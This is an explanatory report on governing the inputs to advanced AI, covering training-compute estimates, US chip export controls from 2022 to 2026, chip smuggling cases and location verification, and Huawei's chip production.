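# Controlling the inputs to advanced AI: chips, cloud access, algorithms, models, data and people

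## What goes into an advanced AI system, and what makes an input controllable?

Advanced AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, learn most of what they do from examples. Building one takes specialised computer chips, learning methods, a very large amount of data and people who can combine them. Governments and companies try to control who gets these inputs. The United States requires licences to sell advanced chips to China, AI companies keep their best methods secret, and governments use visas and grants to attract skilled people. They do this partly because of military rivalry, above all between the United States and China, partly because they worry about accidents and misuse, and a good deal for ordinary commercial advantage.

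### The AI triad, and what it leaves out

The usual list of inputs comes from a guide to AI for policymakers that Ben Buchanan wrote in 2020 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarised the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the field this way, and his contribution was to present the division to policymakers. His example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, then ran it on high-performance computers for days while it learned to predict which word comes next.

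Buchanan thought that policymakers neglected computing power, or "compute". In a *Foreign Affairs* article that CSET excerpted, he complained that they treated it as a boring commodity while they argued about data and algorithms, and he called it a point of leverage between nations. He then joined the Biden White House, which restricted chip sales to China in 2022. In late 2025, he said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that events had confirmed how central computing power was. He helped make the policy, so he is not a neutral observer, but the growth in spending on chips since 2020 supports his view.

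Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add people to the triad as a further input, because somebody has to design the algorithms, prepare the data and keep the training process running. Their best example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. A rule on chips or data would have had little effect on that advance, which depended on what a few people knew.

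Rented computing also needs separate treatment, because the company using a chip may not own it. A few very large companies own the chips they use, but most AI development takes place on chips rented over the internet from cloud providers. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business. A company in one country can therefore train a model on chips located in a second country and owned by a firm from a third. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip ownership and chip use separately. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use, whoever owns the hardware.

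Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Although the weights are an output, governments and companies try to control them too, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Electricity is another physical input, since large clusters of chips need a great deal of it.

### How much computing a training run takes

The adjustable numbers in a model are its parameters. During training, the model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token in a calculation called the forward pass. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next. It then works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, a step called the backward pass, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Repeated over trillions of tokens, these adjustments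 produce a model that can write, translate and program. This stage is called pretraining, and developers usually follow it with shorter stages that make the model more useful.

The unit for measuring all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, adding four, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results inside the network. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, the operations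 for each run are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the group's database of AI models, gives the same rule with the number of runs through the data included.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, makes a convenient example because its developer published the figures. DeepSeek (2024) reported 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses only 37 billion for any one token. This design, a "mixture of experts", sends each token through a small part of the network. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so only they enter the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

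6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high. Epoch AI put the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times the correct figure.

An outsider who does not know a model's design can estimate its total training computation by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the chip's top speed, then scaling the answer down, because large runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of that speed. For an OpenAI image model that took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, Epoch AI assumed 30% and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The calculation can also be run in reverse as a check on DeepSeek's figures. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, so the total above implies that each chip averaged about 330 trillion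 operations a second.

The rule is rough but good enough for most policy. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) found that a fuller count was 12% higher than the rule's estimate for the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models and 20% higher for the largest. Legal thresholds have tended to be powers of ten, so errors of that size rarely affect whether a model crosses one.

The formula's omissions matter more. In reinforcement learning, now a common later stage of training, the model writes answers and the training program adjusts it according to how well they score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this stage separately, at about ten operations per parameter for each token of the answers. This covers a forward pass to write the answer, another through a reference copy of the model, and the usual training computation. In distillation, a developer trains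 a small model on the judgements of a larger one. The total should then include the larger model's computation, and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two operations per token for each of the larger model's active parameters. The formula also omits the experiments before the final run, which DeepSeek left out of its published cost. Anyone who writes a FLOP threshold into law has to decide which of these to count.

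### What makes an input controllable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because of four properties. Each property can be used to assess how controllable any input is.

Large-scale training is hard to hide from outsiders. It uses tens of thousands of AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for the calculations AI requires. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues calculated that one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, at some cost. Even after finding the building, an inspector would need the operator's records to learn what the machines are doing, and those records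 may contain customers' private information.

An input is also easier to control if it can be counted. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. "Compute" can mean either the capacity of the hardware, in operations per second, or the total work in a training run, in FLOP. Export controls on chips use capacity, while rules about models use the total. Skill has no comparable unit. Citation counts are a rough measure of a scientist's output, but they vary by field and favour older researchers.

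A controllable input must also be what economists call excludable, meaning that a government or company can withhold it. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A hacker may gain temporary access, but the operator can cut it off and still has the chip. Copies of a published paper or dataset, however, survive after the author deletes the original. Patents, contracts and criminal law offer some protection against copying, but they work badly across borders.

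The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply. If only a few firms can make something, a government has few to deal with, and a buyer they refuse has no other supplier. Sastry and colleagues point to the chip industry, where single companies dominate several steps of production, but say this could change.

They also rated the inputs, along with the finished model, on all four:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
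|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These labels are the authors' judgements from February 2024 and call for some caution. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the longer paper. The paper deals only with deep learning, the compute-intensive kind of AI that now dominates, and the authors admit that this choice tilts the comparison towards compute. They also warn that control can threaten privacy and concentrate power, so a high score does not by itself make control a good idea.

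Besides the four properties, policymakers need to know whether an input is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less of it for others. Ideas and data files are non-rival because any number of people can use them at once, while a chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another. A non-rival input can still be excludable. For example, the owner of a training method can keep others from using it as long as it stays secret. If control fails, a smuggler gets only the chips they take, while someone who steals a file can copy it as many times as they like.

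Control also depends on whether an input can be replaced, since withholding it achieves little if the target can use more of something else. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and a developer can sometimes run a small model many times and pick the best answer instead of using a large one. How far such substitution goes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a firm at the frontier and one content to follow a year behind.

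Controls also become outdated. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper four months later, no publicly known model had reached that level. Epoch AI dates the first to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, a month after President Trump revoked the order. From current trends, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold that no model reaches at first can therefore cover dozens within a few years. Efficiency creates the opposite problem, because developers learn to get the same ability from a smaller run, which may fall below the threshold.

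Heim and colleagues point out that how much this ageing matters depends on whether the aim is relative or absolute. As long as more compute continues to make models more capable, the most capable ones will probably come from a few developers with very large clusters, and a government can still find those developers through their chips. Preventing anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous ability is harder, because each gain in efficiency brings it within reach of more people.

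### Goods, services, information and people

An input that passes every test is still governed by a particular body of law, and a rule written for one kind of thing may not apply to another. US export law is the clearest example.

An AI chip is a physical good that passes from a sender to a recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, can require a licence before anyone ships a listed chip to a listed country. It can also require one before a foreign buyer sends the chip on to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country.

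A rented chip stays in place, and its user receives only the results of a calculation. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The regulations still applied to Americans who knew that their service would directly help with missile projects in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, but training an AI model was not among these listed uses.

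Seventeen years later the bureau found a way round the problem by regulating the hardware instead of the rental. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain foreign-based or foreign-owned companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. (Its text refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order of September 2026 had federal agencies use that term for all AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this an end-use control, in which the chip is still the regulated item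 and renting it out to such a company is a use that requires permission.

An algorithm is information, and whether export controls apply to information depends largely on whether it is already public. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export regulations, with some exceptions, once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution. Publishing them in a journal that anyone can subscribe to or placing them in an open library is enough. A company's unpublished training method may therefore need an export licence only until its inventor posts it online. Training data is also information, although privacy and copyright law apply to much of it too. For model weights, a BIS rule of January 2025 created an export classification covering certain weights. The government announced four months later that it would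 not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification, as Morrison Foerster note.

Sastry and colleagues observe that researchers' privacy and freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what a government may do about talent. That mostly leaves funding for education and research and the power to grant or refuse visas. Export law applies indirectly, by restricting the information researchers can receive. If an employer in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. The employee is still free to work on anything else.

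### The kinds of lever

Heim and colleagues sort compute policies by purpose: to see who is building what, to shift resources between projects, or to enforce rules. Sorting by method is more useful for comparing inputs, because the same few methods recur.

Denial, or refusing to supply an input, is the bluntest form of control. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it updated the restrictions a year later. China responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Denial requires an input that the seller can withhold, and it works best where the buyer has no other supplier.

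A government can also allow a transaction on conditions and monitor what follows. Executive Order 14110 took this approach. Besides the notices from developers, it called for reports on foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large training run. Licensing and monitoring work only if the government can detect and count the input. Licensing can also amount to denial, because refusing every application has the same effect as a ban. BIS says it will judge applications case by case for data centres that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau, so the strictness of the new rule will depend on those decisions.

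Secrecy is mostly used by companies. OpenAI disclosed much more about how it built GPT-2 in 2019 than about GPT-4 in 2023, and Sastry and colleagues expected leading developers to disclose even less in future. Keeping information secret requires no regulator or licence, but only someone who already has the information can do it, and one leak can end the secrecy permanently.

Attraction and subsidy, by contrast, add to a country's own supply. At the time of their paper, Sastry and colleagues put the chip-manufacturing subsidies of the United States and the European Union at $50 billion each. The United States and Britain were also setting up public computing resources for researchers who could not afford commercial prices. A visa programme for engineers adds to the supply of skilled people. These measures don't require keeping anybody out, so governments can use them even for inputs that no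 government could withhold. They do involve choices about who gains. For example, paying for researchers' time on commercial clouds is quicker than building public machines, but it strengthens the largest cloud providers and leaves most other countries more dependent on foreign ones.

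## Can the supply of AI chips be controlled?

Compute ranks as the most controllable input partly because so few firms can supply it. Making an advanced AI chip takes about six steps spread across several countries, and even the United States does not have all of them at home. A government that controls one step can hold up the rest, but it usually needs its allies' help.

### How an AI chip is made, and who can withhold it

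A chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of microscopic switches called transistors. A lithography machine prints their pattern by shining light onto a silicon disc, or wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. A chipmaker without these machines can use older ones that use deep ultraviolet light and print each layer in several passes, but this is slower and more expensive, and more can go wrong.

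A fabrication plant, or foundry, uses these machines to turn wafers into dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. A die's transistor density largely determines how much it can calculate. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI put the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, reaches 113 million.

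A processor die sits idle while it waits for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. In the packaging step, a factory mounts these stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of fine connections. Packaging can also join several processor dies into one chip, which gives a company with poor transistors another way to raise performance. The firm that designs the chip decides how these parts fit together and usually owns no factory. Server makers then build the finished chips into computers, which they sell.

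| Step | Leading firms outside China | Governments with the most say |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon for older types | Netherlands, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC; also ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia; also AMD and Google | United States |
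| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | United States, Taiwan and the countries where buyers operate |

The United States has more legal reach than the table shows. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with the help of American technology, and nearly every advanced foundry uses American equipment. It has still sought its allies' cooperation, because they can inspect their own factories and stop their own companies from repairing machines already in China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing rules for chipmaking equipment in 2023. China also has leverage over the supply chain because it is the main refiner of gallium and rare earths, and it has restricted exports of both.

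The AI chip supply chain is much less concentrated at its last step, the sale of servers. One company makes the best lithography machines, but many firms sell servers, and their customers can resell them. Most known leaks of finished chips have occurred at this step.

### Measuring a chip

Export officials need a number that separates chips requiring a licence from the rest. Since October 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP:

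TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for comparisons, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The chip performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS excludes that figure.

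Analysts also use TPP to express a company's total output as a single number of "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's TPP by the H100's. But TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, not how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and chip designers have made use of both omissions.

### US policy from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic performance and one for the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic performance of its best chips but had slower connections. Both were legal to sell to China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

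A year later the government dropped the connection test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area. The controls also came to cover companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but read its memory faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, so the H20 was better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

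In December 2024 the government extended its controls further up the supply chain to HBM itself, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the rule took effect.

The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which applied to almost the whole world and covered model weights as well as chips. It gave about 18 close allies wide access to advanced chips, kept China and other arms-embargoed countries out, and set limits for all other countries. Each country in this last group had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though some buyers could qualify for more. The rule's supporters wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest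 AI data centres in friendly hands. Nvidia objected that it would drive customers towards Chinese suppliers, and many of the countries with limits resented them. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

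Policy on sales to China itself changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences to sell the H20 there. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

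BIS put the decision into a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The memory limit deals with the weakness that the H20 had exposed. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit just above it. An exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

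There was also confusion over whether sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement may have let these subsidiaries buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

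The November 2026 rule on rented chips also changed the controls on sales. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Morrison Foerster add that the rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and formally removed the Diffusion Rule.

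As of early December 2026, a Chinese company in China can apply for H200-class chips and may get them, but it can expect to be refused Blackwell chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates each Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100s. The company's subsidiaries in other countries face a presumption of refusal even for the H200. But no rule prohibits sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, as Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* One such firm, Aivres, is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List (the US list of organisations that need special licences), but can buy AI chips from other companies without a licence.

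### How many chips get through

Nobody outside the trade has a count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used largely press investigations and other evidence about the grey market to estimate how many reached China during 2024. It estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement improved from one year to the next. But if the middle estimate is right and most of the chips were H100s or similar, together they had more computing power than one of China's largest AI data centres has now.

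Criminal cases give firmer evidence, but of far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. These cases give only a minimum for the total, because prosecutors can charge only the people they catch.

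The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, involves more money but is less certain. According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and lenders supplied billions of dollars, which Megaspeed spent on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because, on paper, they were selling to a Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting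 chips from Nvidia's other customers.

Some of this may have been lawful. At the time, a Chinese company could rent chips in a Singapore or Malaysian data centre without breaking US export rules. Shipping the chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal, and so would selling them to a Chinese company that used a local company as a front. Public evidence does not show how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, were rented out, shipped on or sold in these ways. Epoch AI prices a Blackwell B300 at roughly $40,000, so each billion dollars would buy up to 25,000 of them, and the split between lawful and unlawful uses could change the national estimate considerably.

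Senators tried to get that number from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026. The case had become a scandal the month before, after reports of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not previously acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written evidence, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

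McGuire called the answers on quantity evasive and saw at least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia. He has long advocated strict controls, but his timeline supports a narrower point. A new company with little money was about to buy billions of dollars' worth of a restricted product, and the ordinary checks did not stop it. The rules made the seller responsible for finding out who was really buying, even though the seller profited from the sale.

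Restricted components also get past the controls. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules had barred TSMC from serving Huawei since 2020, but a foundry may not know who an order is really for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. McGuire writes that the government had not fully enforced these restrictions. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways around the presumption.

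### Chips that report their location

After a chip is exported, the government has to trust the buyer or send someone to check on it. BIS has few officers abroad, so members of Congress have proposed making chips easier to trace. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a method of checking whether advanced chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the options for checking.

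A location signal relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is farther away. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware to prevent another machine from answering in its place.

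A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China or in the right building on a congested network. A chip that never responds could be in a smuggler's warehouse, switched off for repairs or cut off from the internet for security. The method can clear honest owners cheaply and give inspectors a shorter list of places to visit, but it cannot by itself find a missing chip. It also cannot identify who is using a chip over the internet, so it would not have helped against Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia. Chips sold without the feature might not support it.

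The industry has disputed whether the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company does sell a related tool called Fleet Intelligence. Announced in December 2025, it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. At first Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In his Senate statement, Huang presented it as a way to do so, though it works only if the customer wants to be monitored.

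Another objection is that foreign buyers may suspect that a chip able to report its location can do other things. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects instead that the bill is too weak. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement, and it lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal training, compares this with nuclear inspections, which have to come at short notice because an owner with time to prepare can move the evidence.

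Congress was close to acting on chip controls in early December. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three of them. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill would require businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over advanced chip exports and ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months. It also contains a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allies to end sales of more of the chipmaking tools that China can still buy. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

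### What China makes for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power (about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million). At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that figure rises to 6%. The comparison uses on-paper performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably lowers what its users get in practice.

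Memory is what holds production down. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, and Epoch's breakdown of the 2026 chips by type of memory shows how Huawei has coped:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
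| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. A third depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile of it to run out during 2026. The size of that stockpile is plausible. *Escape Velocity*, a study by the analyst firm Futurum, counts eight stacks in each 910C, so a stockpile of 10 million stacks would supply 1.25 million chips, which is within Epoch's range of one to two million.

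Weak fabrication has also affected Huawei's chip designs. The new Ascend 950 has about half the TPP of an H100, while the older 910C has about three-quarters. Epoch attributes this difference to where the dies were made. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC, where large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei made them smaller. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Such a system can combine a great deal of computing power, but messages between distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well it performs.

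Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, used satellite pictures to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so they counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three showed signs of operation, such as moving fans. From Huawei's sales over time, allowing four months for installation, they estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

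The method has weak points. The pictures show a site's cooling capacity but not its type of chip, which has to be inferred from sales. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, and a country can spread its computing over many buildings. But the result agrees with the production estimate, and neither is consistent with a large hidden supply of Huawei chips.

DeepSeek has had more success running models on Chinese chips than training them. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is less demanding, because the work divides into many small jobs and a fault in one need not stop the others. In December 2026, according to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic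 for its V4.1 Flash model.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Its money pays for Huawei's next chip, and its engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Nvidia built much of its software lead by working with demanding customers in this way, and Epoch AI thinks that something similar could happen in China. Huang, whose company would benefit, argues that America gains if the world builds its AI on American technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* endorses a warning by Gerard DiPippo of RAND that the Chinese state will keep supporting its technology firms even if the economy is weak, and that nobody should be surprised when they catch up further.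 Futurum judges China to be only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory.

The reply is that orders and determination cannot replace machines that China is unable to buy or build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI's later comparison gives nearly the same figure for 2027. Epoch AI also expects China to start producing advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds poor software as another bottleneck and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

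Epoch's projections can test both positions, because they separate the supply of memory from the quality of the chips. They assume that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

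China is catching up quickly in memory, as the critics say, but Nvidia's chips are also improving, so Huawei's total output in 2028 would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if smuggling somehow gave Huawei ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These are projections from an outside group, and they rely on industry estimates of how fast CXMT, China's main memory maker, can expand. They also leave out other Chinese chip designers, which Epoch expects to take about a third of CXMT's HBM by 2028. Including them might raise the Chinese total by half. For some of the work of running models, memory speed is a better measure than arithmetic, and by that measure Huawei's projected share in 2028 is about 3%. The gap remains large after any of these adjustments.

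It is harder to establish whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry, since nobody can observe that industry without them. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, so not all of the growth is a response to US controls. The effect also depends on the type of control. Refusing to sell finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, as the critics say, but refusing to sell lithography machines and HBM limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei's output is currently limited by the supply of these inputs rather than by demand, so more orders would do little to raise it this year or next. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not satisfy buyers at home.

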